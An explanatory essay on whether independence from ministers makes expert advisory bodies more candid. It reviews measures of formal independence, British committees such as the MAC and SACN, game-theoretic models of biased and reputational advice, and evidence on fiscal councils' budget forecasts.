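# Does arm's-length status make technical advisory bodies more candid?

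## What do "arm's length" and "candid" mean, and how can the link be tested?

An arm's-length body is a public organisation that a government sets up, and usually pays for, but that ministers do not run from day to day. Governments create such bodies for reasons such as bringing in specialists or showing action after a scandal. Another recurring reason is the hope that people who do not answer to a minister will report bad news that a minister's own staff would soften. British guidance dating from 2010 allowed a new public body only if it passed at least one of three tests, one of which was whether the work had to be done independently of ministers "to establish facts and/or figures with integrity". Gill and Dalton (2023), in *When should public bodies exist?*, think the tests are too narrow, but they keep independence from ministers among the grounds they would use instead.

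That hope applies to several quite different bodies. A fiscal watchdog is a team of public economists who forecast the budget or check the finance ministry's forecast. *Designing Effective Independent Fiscal Institutions* (von Trapp and Nicol, 2017) reported that the number of watchdogs in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had more than tripled in a decade. A central bank sets interest rates and publishes forecasts and warnings about the financial system. A drug advisory committee tells a medicines regulator whether a product works and is safe enough to sell, while a scientific committee reviews evidence for a ministry, on diet or chemicals for instance. A frontier AI evaluator tests the most capable AI models or checks their developers' safety claims. Central banks make binding decisions, but most of the others can only give written findings or advice that nobody has to act on.

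### Six parts of formal independence

Arm's-length status is a legal or organisational arrangement that puts a body outside the direct control of those who commission or receive its findings. This independence is a matter of degree. Formal independence is what the law or the founding document grants. Actual independence is how far the body's members decide in practice without interference or fear of it. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, define political independence so that a regulator falls short of it if it takes politicians' preferences into account, even if no minister intervenes.

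The formal independence of a body that gives findings depends on who appoints its members, how long they serve and who can remove them, who sets its budget, who chooses what it studies, what information it can get, and whether it can publish without permission.

Scholars turn such rules into numerical scores. Later researchers have both used and criticised the score in Gilardi (2002), *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*. It consists of 21 questions in five groups: the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its regulatory powers. Each answer scores between 0 and 1. A term of more than eight years for the agency's head scores 1, a five-year term scores 0.60, and a fixed term under four years scores 0.20. If the law rules out dismissing the head, the answer scores 1. If it allows dismissal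 only for reasons unrelated to policy, the answer scores 0.67, and if the appointer can dismiss at will, it scores 0. Gilardi averages the answers within each group and then averages the five groups, but concedes that any way of combining them is arbitrary. Across seven West European countries, the scores ranged from 0, where a ministry did the regulating itself, to 0.75 for the Belgian and Italian energy regulators.

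The index suits regulators but fits advisers badly. The group on powers has only one question, on which a purely consultative body scores 0. A perfectly insulated adviser could therefore score at most (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.80, for a reason unrelated to insulation. None of the 21 questions covers agenda, access to information or the right to publish, which are central to an adviser's work.

Hanretty and Koop also object to the powers question, because an agency can have few powers and use them freely, or many and use them on instruction. They applied Gilardi's questions to 175 agencies and used a technique from exam marking to estimate, from the pattern of answers, which questions track a common underlying trait. Four questions did not: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the agency must report to parliament, and whether it alone regulates its sector. The length of board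 members' terms was the best single indicator of the trait. Hanretty and Koop accept that the method of appointment may still affect actual independence, so it stays among the six.

Other fields have their own scores. *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (Adrian, Khan and Menand, 2024) weights the legal features of central banks using a survey of 87 people, mostly governors and general counsels. They know which protections count but also have an interest in the answer. The *Comparative IFI Dataset* codes the law on 44 fiscal watchdogs in 39 countries up to the end of 2018.

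The official documents of two British committees illustrate the six parts. The Migration Advisory Committee (MAC) is an advisory non-departmental public body, the British term for an arm's-length committee of outside experts. Its terms are in a framework document (Home Office, 2025). The Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition (SACN) is an "expert committee", which is also made up of outside experts but sits within a department, here the Department of Health and Social Care. Its terms are in a code of practice (SACN, 2023).

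| Part | MAC (arm's-length body) | SACN (committee inside a department) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Home Secretary appoints the chair and members | A senior health official appoints them, after open competition and interview by a panel that includes an independent assessor |
| Tenure and removal | Terms of up to three years, renewable; the framework document lists no grounds for removal | Usually two or three years, renewable up to about ten; officials can remove a member for failing in the role or for unfit conduct |
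| Budget | Home Office money; Home Office civil servants staff the secretariat but take direction only from the committee | The department supplies the secretariat and contracts members for up to ten days a year |
| Agenda | Ministers commission work and can change the workplan at any time; the committee can also pick topics | The committee sets its own agenda and also answers departments' questions |
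| Access to information | The Home Office undertakes to supply data; the committee can delay a report if data come late | Secretariat and observers should pass on relevant information that their departments hold |
| Right to publish | The committee publishes its reports when it sees fit | Papers and minutes go online; every review goes to an open meeting, a public consultation or both before it is final |

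The MAC scores very low on Gilardi's scale. A single minister appoints its members (0) for terms of under four years (0.20), the government funds it (0) and its role is consultative (0). The Home Office allocates its budget, which the Migration Advisory Committee (2024) put at £1,350,000 for 2023–24. Yet the committee controls the release of its own reports and can take up subjects that no minister raised, and its rules require it to publish any significant disagreement among its members.

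The committee inside the department does not look obviously weaker, and its members have slightly more written protection against removal than the MAC's. Both committees fall short of the typical regulator in Hanretty and Koop's survey. According to *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report 2009* (2009), that regulator's leaders serve renewable five-year terms and can be removed only for reasons unrelated to their decisions.

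The MAC's formal rights have proved weakest in practice on access to information. In June 2026 its interim chair wrote to the Home Secretary that gaps in the data had limited, and were still limiting, the robustness of its recommendations. The Migration Advisory Committee's *MAC Data Access Letter to the Home Secretary* (2026) gives the example that, without a link between visa records and benefits records, the committee cannot answer basic questions about which groups of migrants claim benefits. A body can therefore be free to give its views but lack the data it needs to form them.

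### Independent of whom?

A body's sponsor is the government, agency or funder that sets it up, pays it or receives its advice. The assessed party is the ministry, company or product that its findings are about. For a fiscal watchdog, the two are nearly the same, since the government pays for a verdict on its own budget. For a drug committee, they are separate, since a regulator asks for advice about a company's product. For AI evaluators, it varies from body to body, and a developer can be both sponsor and assessed party.

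*How "independence" drives governance and form choices*, a paper by Mabbett, an official at New Zealand's State Services Commission, treats "independent from whom?" as one of the first questions to settle when designing an independent body. Mabbett compares a government that funds its own critics to a car owner who pays a mechanic to find faults. The comparison only partly holds, because a car owner wants to know about the faults, whereas a minister close to an election may prefer not to hear about the deficit, or at least not in public.

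A body that is independent of its sponsor can still depend on the party it assesses. Gilardi's index gives an agency the top score of 1 on funding if it takes no government money. But Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, note that the money may instead come from fees paid by the regulated firms, so an agency funded entirely by the industry it judges would also score 1. In Britain, licensing fees pay for the Commission on Human Medicines. When Gilardi and Maggetti measure independence in practice rather than in law, they avoid the problem by scoring independence from politicians and from regulated firms separately, using signs such as how often staff move between the two sides and who influences the budget.

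### What counts as candour

Candour means reporting what the evidence shows fully, plainly and on time, even when it is unwelcome to someone who can punish the body. Nobody can observe a forecaster's sincerity, but four signs of candour can be observed.

One measure of candor is the direction of forecast errors. Suppose a ministry forecasts a deficit of 2% of national income five years running, and the outcomes are 3, 2.5, 3.5, 2 and 3%. The forecasts miss by 0.8 points on average, and every miss makes the government's finances look better than they turn out to be. This is optimism bias, an average tendency to predict better outcomes than occur. A rival whose forecasts also miss by 0.8 points on average, but are too high about as often as too low, is equally accurate but shows no optimism bias.

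Omissions are harder to detect because a researcher needs to know what the body knew. Drafts, minutes and underlying data can reveal findings left out of the published report. Wording is plain if an ordinary reader can find the main point among the qualifications. Timing covers the gap between finishing a report and releasing it, and above all whether the report appeared before or after the vote or decision it was relevant to.

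Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A recession can push errors in the same direction for several years, security concerns can justify an omission, and a hedge may reflect real doubt. No single sign therefore proves self-censorship, in which advisers soften or leave out a finding because they expect a bad reaction, without being told to.

The signs of candour are also informative only when the evidence is unwelcome to someone with some power over the body's money, members or future. When the economy is booming, a candid forecaster and a compliant one publish the same cheerful report. A watchdog's long record of publishing without trouble is therefore weak evidence of candour if the government was content with everything it published.

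Advice can be blunt without being accurate. A forecaster who predicts a crisis every year is blunt but mostly wrong. A newly independent body may even lean towards harshness to show its independence, and a count of critical reports would make it look more candid for doing so. Checking for errors that are too harsh as well as too favourable guards against this. Forecasts are therefore better test material than recommendations, because they can be compared with outcomes.

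### Separating the effect of independence from its causes

If countries with independent fiscal watchdogs have less optimistic budget forecasts, the watchdogs may be responsible. But perhaps only governments able to tolerate pessimistic forecasts were willing to set up a watchdog, and their finance ministries were already making realistic forecasts. This selection problem is the main obstacle to learning about the effects of arm's-length status from a simple comparison.

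Governments do not grant independence at random. Gilardi found that economic regulators had more independence than regulators of food or medicines, and that regulators had less in countries with many veto players, the parties or institutions whose consent a change of policy needs. Those two factors and their interaction accounted for nearly half the variation in independence scores. Gilardi was testing the theory that governments delegate to make their promises believable, which implies a bias opposite to the one above. A government whose figures nobody trusts gains most from handing them to outsiders, so watchdogs could cluster where the record is worst and look less useful than they are. Fashion also plays a part, as Gilardi and Maggetti report that governments are more likely to create an independent regulator when more of them already exist elsewhere. That helps researchers a little,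 since a government that copies its neighbours has not shown that it is willing to hear bad news.

Hanretty and Koop, in *Shall the law set them free?*, point out that the usual case for independent regulators assumes that formal independence leads to actual independence, which affects decisions and then outcomes. The equivalent assumption for candour is that legal independence leads to actual independence, which affects what the body publishes. But legal and actual independence often differ, so if a study finds no link between a body's legal status and the candour of its reports, the law may not have made the body independent in practice, or actual independence may not have made its reports more candid.

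Research designs differ in how much of this they can rule out. The weakest is cross-country correlation, in which researchers score each country's bodies for independence and check whether higher scores go with franker findings. This design can easily cover many countries, but it does not address the selection problem. Its results also depend on how independence is scored. When Hanretty and Koop reran one of Gilardi's later analyses, of 106 regulators, with their revised score, a result about governments at high risk of losing office disappeared.

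Comparing the same body before and after a reform is better, because the country and its political habits stay roughly constant. But reforms usually coincide with other changes, such as a new government or a crisis. SACN, for example, lost its arm's-length classification in 2010 and became an expert committee. Members worried about losing influence, but the Cabinet Office's *Functional Review of Bodies Providing Expert Advice to Government* (2017) judged the worry unfounded, citing the committee's influential 2015 report on carbohydrates and sugar. That doesn't show the committee stayed candid, because a committee can also gain influence by being agreeable. Testing candour would require comparing its reports from before and after 2010 on the four signs, ideally alongside those of a similar committee whose status never changed.

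A side-by-side comparison has a dependent and an independent assessor judge the same thing, such as next year's deficit, so differences in the difficulty of the case drop out. The assessors may still differ in skill or data, and they also watch each other. A ministry that knows a watchdog will publish a rival forecast may forecast more cautiously, which shrinks the gap precisely because the watchdog is working. Some comparisons are easily mistaken for this design. The Cabinet Office reviewers noted that Britain's committees on toxicity and mutagenicity were arm's-length bodies while the committee on carcinogenicity was not, and that this made no difference to how they operated. However, the three committees answer different questions and share a joint annual report. The reviewers, whose brief was to slim down the set of public bodies, also relied heavily on what chairs and departments told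 them.

Random assignment is the strongest design. If a lottery decides who pays or picks an assessor, a government's tolerance for bad news cannot explain the result. But no one will randomly assign independent central banks to countries, so researchers randomise one feature of arm's-length status at a time, often where less is at stake than in government. Such an experiment can show how payment affects an assessor's judgement, but not how a committee chair behaves a year before reappointment.

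## Why would independence change what experts say?

A simple algebraic model lets researchers test the hope that arm's-length status makes advisers more candid, and helps them see what could go wrong.

### A report pulled between the truth and a wish

Suppose an expert believes that the economy will grow by t per cent next year, while the sponsor, here a finance ministry, would like to see p per cent. The expert has to publish some figure r, and dislikes both misreporting and displeasing the ministry. Say that the expert picks the r that makes this sum as small as possible:

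(r − t)² + k(r − p)²

The weight k stands for pressure. It is 0 for an expert with nothing to fear or gain from the ministry, and 1 for an expert who minds disappointing the ministry as much as being wrong. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, so 2(r − t) + 2k(r − p) = 0, which rearranges to

r = (t + kp) / (1 + k)

The published figure is therefore a weighted average of what the expert believes and what the ministry wants, where k is the weight on the ministry's preference relative to the expert's belief. If the expert correctly believes growth is 1% and the ministry prefers 2%, an expert with k = 1 publishes (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5%. A better-protected expert, say with k = 0.25, publishes (1 + 0.25 × 2) / 1.25 = 1.2%.

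The bias, r − t, equals k(p − t) / (1 + k). It is zero if there is no pressure or if the ministry's preferred figure matches the true one, and it grows with the gap between those figures. With k still at 0.25 and a recession coming (t = −2%), the expert publishes −1.2%, so the error is 0.8 points instead of 0.2 in a year when an honest forecast matters most.

Most of the six parts of formal independence affect k. For example, long terms and a protected budget make the ministry's displeasure easier to bear. Access to information instead affects t, the belief itself.

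Adding the assessed party, which prefers a figure a and has a pull of weight m, gives r = (t + kp + ma) / (1 + k + m) by the same calculation. Suppose a panel rates a drug whose true benefit is 1. The regulator that appointed the panel would like a 2, and so would the manufacturer, which pays several members as consultants. With k = 0.25 and m = 1, the panel reports 3.5 / 2.25, or about 1.56. If a reform frees the panel completely from the regulator, so that k = 0, the report falls only to 1.5.

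Greater independence can even make a panel less accurate. Suppose that after a recent scandal the regulator wants a harsh verdict of 0, the manufacturer still wants 2, and both weights are 1. The two pressures cancel, and the panel reports exactly 1. If the panel becomes legally independent of the regulator but not the manufacturer, it reports 1.5, which is further from the truth.

### Can the reader undo the bias?

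A reader who knows k and p can work out what the expert believed, since t = r + k(r − p). If the published figure is 1.5%, k = 1 and the ministry wanted 2%, the expert believed 1.5 − 0.5 = 1%. When everyone understands the pressure, it embarrasses the expert but doesn't mislead the reader.

Pressure does harm when readers don't know both what the ministry wanted and how hard it pushed (k). If they know that it wanted 2% but not how hard it pushed, a published 1.5% could mean that the experts believe 1.5% (k = 0), 1.375% (k = 0.25) or 1% (k = 1). If they know that k = 1 but not what the ministry wanted, they still cannot work out the experts' belief, which would be 1% if the ministry wanted 2% and zero if it wanted 3%. So arm's-length status could help readers even if it reduced pressure only slightly, as long as it made the pressure easier to gauge. Publishing a minister's letters to the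 body might have some of the same benefit.

Working backwards from r to t also magnifies noise. If the expert rounds to the nearest half point, the published figure can be off by up to 0.25, and the reader's estimate of t by up to 0.25 × (1 + k), which is a full point when k = 3. As k grows, r gets closer to p, so the published figure carries less information about anything except the ministry's wishes.

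A bigger problem is that this result assumes the expert suffers, in conscience or in professional standing, for every step away from the truth. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, finds that as the penalty for misreporting shrinks, the outcome approaches that of "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that carry no direct penalty and that nobody can verify. Under cheap talk, subtracting a known bias no longer works.

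### Vague messages

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic account of cheap talk. In its model, a better-informed sender advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. If their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose a minister wants to base the budget on the correct growth figure but knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4%. The expert knows the figure but wants the budget to assume growth 0.4 points higher, perhaps out of sympathy for public spending. If the minister believed exact numbers, the expert would add 0.4 points. The minister would learn to subtract 0.4, the expert would then add more, and soon the minister could learn nothing from exact numbers.

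The expert can still send a cruder message, either "below 1.2%" or "above 1.2%", and the minister then plans on the middle of that range, 0.6% or 2.6%. When true growth is exactly 1.2%, the expert's ideal plan is 1.6%, which is equally far from both, so the expert has no reason to lie about whether growth is above or below 1.2%. If the disagreement shrinks to 0.2 points, three ranges become possible, and if it widens to a full point, the expert can convey nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such ranges exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

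Arm's-length status can make expert advice more or less precise, depending on the audience. If the audience is parliament or the public, freeing an expert from the ministry should bring the expert's interests closer to the audience's and make the findings more precise. But if the audience is the minister, independence may move the expert's interests further from the minister's. An in-house adviser who shares the minister's aims can give an exact and unwelcome number in private, while an outsider with a separate agenda may have to give a range, because the minister would suspect a motive behind a more exact figure.

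One solution is to let the expert decide. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that delegating the decision works better than asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the growth example, if the minister let the expert set the planning figure, it would always be 0.4 points too high, a squared error of 0.16. If the minister kept the decision and used the two-range advice, the squared error would average about 0.49. Ignoring the expert and planning on 2% would be better than delegating only if the disagreement exceeded about 1.15 points. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto over the expert's choice usually leaves the decision-maker worse off.

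Governments have given central banks something like the power to decide, but not fiscal watchdogs or scientific committees. Whether they should give it to those bodies too is less clear than the central bank example suggests. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to find out. An expert with the power to decide studies only what serves their own preferred choice, while an adviser whose word might be discounted can have reason to gather information useful to both sides, so advice works better. *Accept or Reject*, a later paper on the same problem, covers yes-or-no approvals, which are closest to what a drug committee does. It finds that advice and delegation lead to the same outcome when the decision-maker has no information of their own. The expert groups some weak cases with enough strong ones to make approval worthwhile, and the more biased the expert, the more bad projects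 get through.

### Experts with a reputation to protect

The distortions described so far arise because someone prefers a particular answer. Concern for reputation can also distort advice, even when the expert wants exactly what the listener wants.

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, models an adviser who will be consulted again and whose listener cannot tell whether the adviser is honest or biased towards one particular conclusion. Suppose a new fiscal watchdog's evidence is right 75% of the time, and the public thinks the watchdog is equally likely to be honest or to be a friend of the government who will always declare the finances sound. If an honest watchdog reports that the finances are sound and turns out to be right, a rational public lowers the chance that it is honest from 50% to 43%, because a friend of the government would have reported the same thing. If it turns out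 to be wrong, the chance falls to 20%. A warning of trouble, right or wrong, raises the chance to 100%.

The honest watchdog therefore has a reason to warn of trouble it does not see, so that people will listen next time. Readers know that the warnings may be for show and ignore them, so caring more about looking honest makes it harder to do so. Morris proves that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the adviser conveys no information at all in the first round.

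In Morris's model, concern for future credibility also restrains biased advisers and helps the listener learn which advisers are biased, so reputation can improve or worsen advice, depending on the parameter values. The argument also depends on the evidence being a matter of judgement that the adviser cannot prove afterwards. An adviser who can later produce the data can safely report good news, which is a reason for watchdogs to publish their models and data along with their conclusions. The distortion can also run the other way. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, describe circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the offensive position for the sake of their reputations.

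Wanting to look competent creates a different problem from wanting to look honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study experts who have no stake in the decision and want only to seem well informed. An evaluator compares each forecast with what happens and updates an opinion of the forecaster, but this does not in general reward honesty.

Their simplest case has two outcomes, say growth or recession. A forecaster has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Everyone already thinks growth is 90% likely, but the forecaster's evidence points to recession. That evidence raises the chance of recession from 10% to about 21%, which should matter to a finance minister. But growth is still almost four times as likely as recession, so a forecaster who wants to be right predicts growth, and the minister never learns that the risk has doubled. In this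 case, forecasters report their evidence honestly only if the initial probability of growth is between 30% and 70%.

A real forecaster could publish the 21%, but finer messages do not remove the incentive. In the continuous version of the model, the expert still wants to lean towards what everybody already expects, because an extreme forecast looks like the product of bad information. In an earlier version, *Professional Advice* (1999), Ottaviani and Sørensen found that experts can credibly convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength.

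The problem gets worse when experts speak in turn. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy one another and ignore their private information. They thought this required good managers to make correlated mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that paper, showed that it does not. Suppose again that forecasters are right 70% of the time, but that the initial probability of growth is 60%. The first forecaster's evidence points to growth, and the forecaster honestly predicts it. That raises the public probability of growth to 78%. A second forecaster, whose separate evidence points to recession, puts the probability back at 60% and so predicts growth too. The public sees two experts agree, although their evidence conflicts.

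Committee members can herd too. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, find that changing the speaking order reduces herding but does not eliminate it, and that letting junior members speak first is not always best. A committee of more able experts can herd more and reach a worse decision.

This pull towards the consensus does not come from a minister, so statutory protection does not reduce it. In the small model, it would be a third pull that remained after k and m had fallen to zero. An independent body that depends on its professional standing may feel it more than a ministry team does. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, tested the theory in the laboratory and confirmed part of it. People reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected truthful reports. The experiment also found behaviour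 that the standard theory does not predict.

### A government that may prefer a politicised agency

Governments choose how independent to make a body, but all these accounts take the expert's position as given. *A model of public opinion management* (Patacconi and Vikander, 2014) includes that choice. In the model, a government favours a policy, such as a war or a nuclear power station, more than the public does and wants public support for it. An agency reports two pieces of evidence, each favouring either the policy or the status quo. An independent agency reports what it finds. Otherwise, the government chooses how much to bias the agency, and a biased agency reports some unfavourable findings as favourable.

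Tilting the evidence harms the government too, because it sees only the doctored report and may make mistakes as a result. It is also worse for readers than the bias in the small model, because even those who know how often the agency doctors its evidence cannot tell which findings are real, and so cannot recover the original.

Yet the public can sometimes gain when an agency misreports evidence. Suppose each piece of evidence is right 80% of the time, so one finding for a policy and one against leave the odds even. If the agency flips about 14% of unfavourable findings, the same mixed report leaves only a 40% chance that the policy is right, because the favourable finding may be fake. A government that would have gone ahead on honest mixed evidence now holds back, as the public wanted. Patacconi and Vikander conclude that publishing is always best, but that whether the agency should be independent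 depends on the case. Independence is clearly better where public opinion is strong enough to restrain the government, as they expect in mature democracies.

This is an argument about good decisions, and on candour it leaves the case for independence intact. The independent agency is the franker one throughout. What the model puts in doubt is the assumption that franker advice always leads a biased government to choose better. (Beetsma and Debrun's model of fiscal councils is more optimistic, because there the council's main job is to inform voters.)

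### What we should observe

The theories differ on what should happen when a body gains independence from its sponsor, and on where a researcher should look for it.

| Account | What should follow | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from sponsor and assessed party | Optimism shrinks, most of all in bad years; any bias towards the assessed party stays | Forecast errors of dependent and independent bodies for the same year; verdicts of panel members with and without industry ties |
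| Sobel and Crawford | Findings get sharper for an audience whose interests now lie closer to the expert's, and vaguer for one whose interests lie further away | Width of ranges, hedging, differences between private and public advice |
| Dessein | Bodies with power to decide make more use of what they know than bodies that only advise | Central bank decisions compared with advisory reports |
| Morris | Errors lean away from the bias that people suspect, so a watchdog suspected of loyalty is too gloomy | Forecasts that are too pessimistic, especially on matters of minor importance |
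| Ottaviani and Sørensen | Little change: forecasts stay close to the consensus and panels look more united than their evidence | Gaps between published views and drafts, minutes or private data |
| Patacconi and Vikander | The largest gain in honesty comes where reports are public and the government needs support | Published reports compared with confidential ones |

Some of these patterns are easy to miss. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a forecaster who leans towards the consensus can have an average error of zero, as long as readers and forecaster understand the published number in the same way. The leaning can be detected by checking whether the forecaster's private information helps to predict the outcome beyond what the published forecast already predicts. Outsiders rarely have that information, though the transcripts that some central banks release years later come close to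 providing it.

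## Do independent fiscal watchdogs forecast more honestly than finance ministries?

Budget forecasts come out every year, so researchers have a long record to compare with outcomes. Finance ministries also face an obvious temptation to skew the forecasts.

### How a growth forecast shrinks a deficit

Suppose a country has a national income of £1,000 billion, and its government collects 40% of that in taxes and has fixed next year's spending at £440 billion. If the ministry forecasts growth of 3% in cash terms, it expects £412 billion in revenue and a deficit of £28 billion, or 2.7% of national income. If growth turns out to be 2%, revenue is £408 billion and the deficit is £32 billion, or 3.1%. EU countries have promised to keep their deficits within 3% of national income, so in this example one extra point of forecast growth makes a budget that would break the limit appear to meet it.

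The error builds up over time. If the ministry forecasts 3% growth for five years running and gets 2%, revenue in the fifth year falls short by £22 billion, about 2% of national income. A government that promises to fix its deficit in five years therefore gains more from an optimistic forecast than one that promises to fix it next year.

In *Improving Fiscal Policy in the EU* (2006), Jonung and Larch found that official growth forecasts in some euro-area countries were too high year after year, and they argued that independent forecasters should produce them instead. In *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), Frankel and Schreger linked part of the motive for optimistic forecasts to the 3% deficit limit. Euro-area governments often broke the limit but almost never forecast that they would, and their extra optimism came from governments already over it.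 Frankel and Schreger also found less optimism where an independent institution produced its own budget forecasts.

### What changes when a country sets up a watchdog

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, using the International Monetary Fund's list of watchdogs, which the IMF calls fiscal councils. They used the forecasts that 27 EU governments send to the European Commission under a system that began in 1999. For each country and year, they subtracted the estimate published the year after from the forecast made the year before. A positive result means the forecast was too optimistic.

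On simple averages, governments overestimated growth whether or not their country had a fiscal council, but the overestimate was just over 0.1 percentage points smaller where one existed. Forecasts of the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments) were also less optimistic in countries with a council, by about 0.7% of national income.

Those averages mix different periods, however. Two thirds of the 39 councils on the IMF's list date from after 2007, so the forecasts for the 2008–09 crash, nearly all of them far too high, come mostly from countries that had no council at the time. Beetsma and colleagues therefore compared each country with itself over time, after removing whatever affected all the countries in a given year. They also adjusted for public debt, the state of the economy and the strength of the country's fiscal rules (numerical limits on deficits, debt or spending).

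| What the study measured | Estimated effect of a council | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism of growth forecasts (points of growth) | −0.34 | 0.29 | No |
| Optimism of primary balance forecasts (% of national income) | −0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| The same, for a council in place two years earlier | −0.64 | 0.33 | Only at the 10% level |
| Size of growth errors in either direction | +0.25 | 0.43 | No |
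| Size of primary balance errors in either direction | −1.13 | 0.60 | Only at the 10% level |

An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. The effect on the optimism of budget forecasts, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 points less optimism to 0.3 points more. The best-supported benefit of councils is a reduction in the size of budget errors, estimated at about two thirds of the average error, but this measures accuracy rather than optimism.

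The 2018 abstract is properly cautious, calling the evidence tentative and the forecasts only "possibly less optimistic". *Independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019), the journal version, kept both phrases. The 2018 conclusion went further, stating that councils seem to "eliminate" optimistic bias in budget forecasts, which the table does not support.

Beetsma and colleagues had several reasons for caution. Most councils were young, and they differed widely in their tasks and resources. The selection problem also remained, because a government may set up a council in the same year that it decides to clean up its forecasts. To address this, the researchers needed a factor that leads countries to create councils but does not otherwise affect forecasts. They tried several, including euro membership and the share of old people in the population, but found none suitable.

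EU law offers a partial way round the problem. From 2011 it pressed member states to have independent bodies monitor their fiscal rules, so some governments created councils they might never have chosen. If those councils reduced forecast optimism as much as the ones governments set up voluntarily, governments' willingness to hear bad news could not explain the reduction. Beetsma and colleagues made that comparison, but their sample was too small to give a reliable answer.

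The firmest result for budget forecasts is that a one-point rise in the index of fiscal rules went with forecasts that were more optimistic by 0.3% of national income, an estimate almost three times its standard error. This fits Frankel and Schreger's account, since a limit gives a government a reason to forecast that it will comply. For growth forecasts, one version of the calculation suggests that a council makes less difference where rules are tighter.

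Beetsma and colleagues suggest that a council might affect budget forecasts more than growth forecasts because ministries face less competition in forecasting budgets. Banks, international bodies and research institutes all forecast growth, so a ministry far above the consensus looks foolish. Few outsiders can forecast tax receipts and spending in detail, so without a council the ministry has a near-monopoly on those forecasts.

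The study also provides little evidence about whether fiscal councils are candid, because in most countries the ministry still writes the official forecast and the council only checks it. The results therefore mainly describe how ministries behave under scrutiny.

### Outsiders who rely on the ministry's numbers

Some independent forecasters publish their own deficit forecasts, which can be compared directly with governments' forecasts, a comparison the councils study could not make. In *Fiscal forecast errors*, Merola and Pérez (2012) collected deficit forecasts for 15 EU countries for 1999–2007 from the countries' governments, the European Commission and the OECD.

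Over the whole sample, the errors in governments' forecasts did not differ significantly from those in the Commission's and the OECD's. All three sets of forecasts were too optimistic about deficits in election years. With the three pooled, the actual deficit exceeded the forecast by 0.44% of national income more in election years than in other years. This bias was significantly stronger in governments' forecasts, but the Commission and the OECD shared it even though neither faces elections.

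Governments were distinctly more optimistic than the two organisations in good times. They were also more optimistic in the spring forecast for the current year, when there is still time to correct the budget. By autumn the governments' forecasts were the most accurate of the three, probably because ministries can see how much their departments have spent.

Merola and Pérez think the Commission shares governments' election-related bias because of its access to information. Suppose a ministry knows from unpublished tax receipts that the deficit is heading for 3% of national income, but publishes a forecast of 2.4% because an election is near. The Commission's economists would have forecast 2% from public data alone. They know the ministry has better data, so they move their forecast towards 2.4%. This makes it more accurate but also adds political bias, because they see only the total and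 cannot separate the ministry's inside knowledge from its wishful thinking.

Watchdogs could forecast without looking at the ministry's figure, but then they would lose the inside knowledge too. In terms of the previous section's small model, the problem is what the expert believes, so protection from pressure cannot fix it.

Merola and Pérez also work out what an authority that can fine governments for bad forecasts should do. It has to decide how far to drag the official forecast away from the ministry's figure and towards the one that anybody could produce from public data. The best weight on the public-data forecast is

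V(tilt) / (V(tilt) + V(information))

where V(tilt) is the variance of the political tilt, meaning how much it changes unpredictably from one forecast to the next, and V(information) is the variance of the error that outsiders make because they lack the ministry's data. If V(tilt) is 1 and V(information) is 3, the weight is 1/4, and the authority should mostly leave the ministry's figure alone. If the numbers are the other way round, the weight is 3/4. The size of the tilt does not appear in the formula, because readers can undo a constant tilt that they know about.

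The Commission and the OECD are imperfect stand-ins for a national watchdog. Their members are the governments whose budgets they forecast, and these governments can learn of the forecasts in advance and discuss them with the staff. Both bodies also have fewer specialists per country than a ministry does. So the results from 1999–2007 suggest that a council without a legal right to the ministry's data is likely to copy the ministry's optimism, but they don't show that a well-staffed council with that right would.

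### Councils built to inform and councils built for show

A government that dislikes scrutiny can set up a fiscal council with too few powers to cause trouble. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Beetsma and Debrun proposed a way to tell such councils from genuine attempts to inform the public. They reason that voters cannot see how competent their politicians are, so a council that explains what the budget really contains helps voters pick competent governments. It also gives every government, competent or not, a reason to run a smaller deficit, because a small deficit makes it look competent.

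The index therefore measures how well a council is equipped to make public information about the budget clearer. It has four elements:

- a mandate that covers the matters on which the government knows more than the public, such as the accuracy of budget forecasts
- the ability to reach the public, for instance through freely available reports
- a formal part in the budget process, such as a duty on the government to explain why its forecast differs from the council's
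- independence from politics

Beetsma and Debrun calculate the score in two ways. One gives the four elements equal weight, so a council with full marks on everything except independence, where it scores zero, would get three quarters of the maximum. The other treats independence as a necessary condition, so the same council would get zero.

They conclude that almost two thirds of councils are relatively well designed, and that the councils with the best tools for informing the public also tend to have the most independence. The test compares each council with the average of the others and also passes those slightly below it, so a group of mediocre councils could do just as well.

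The index also describes councils on paper, and nobody has shown that councils with higher scores forecast more honestly. In the 2018 study, Beetsma and colleagues tested whether the size of budget errors was related to particular features of a council, such as legal independence or a protected budget, instead of just whether a council existed. They could not identify any feature that mattered more than the others.

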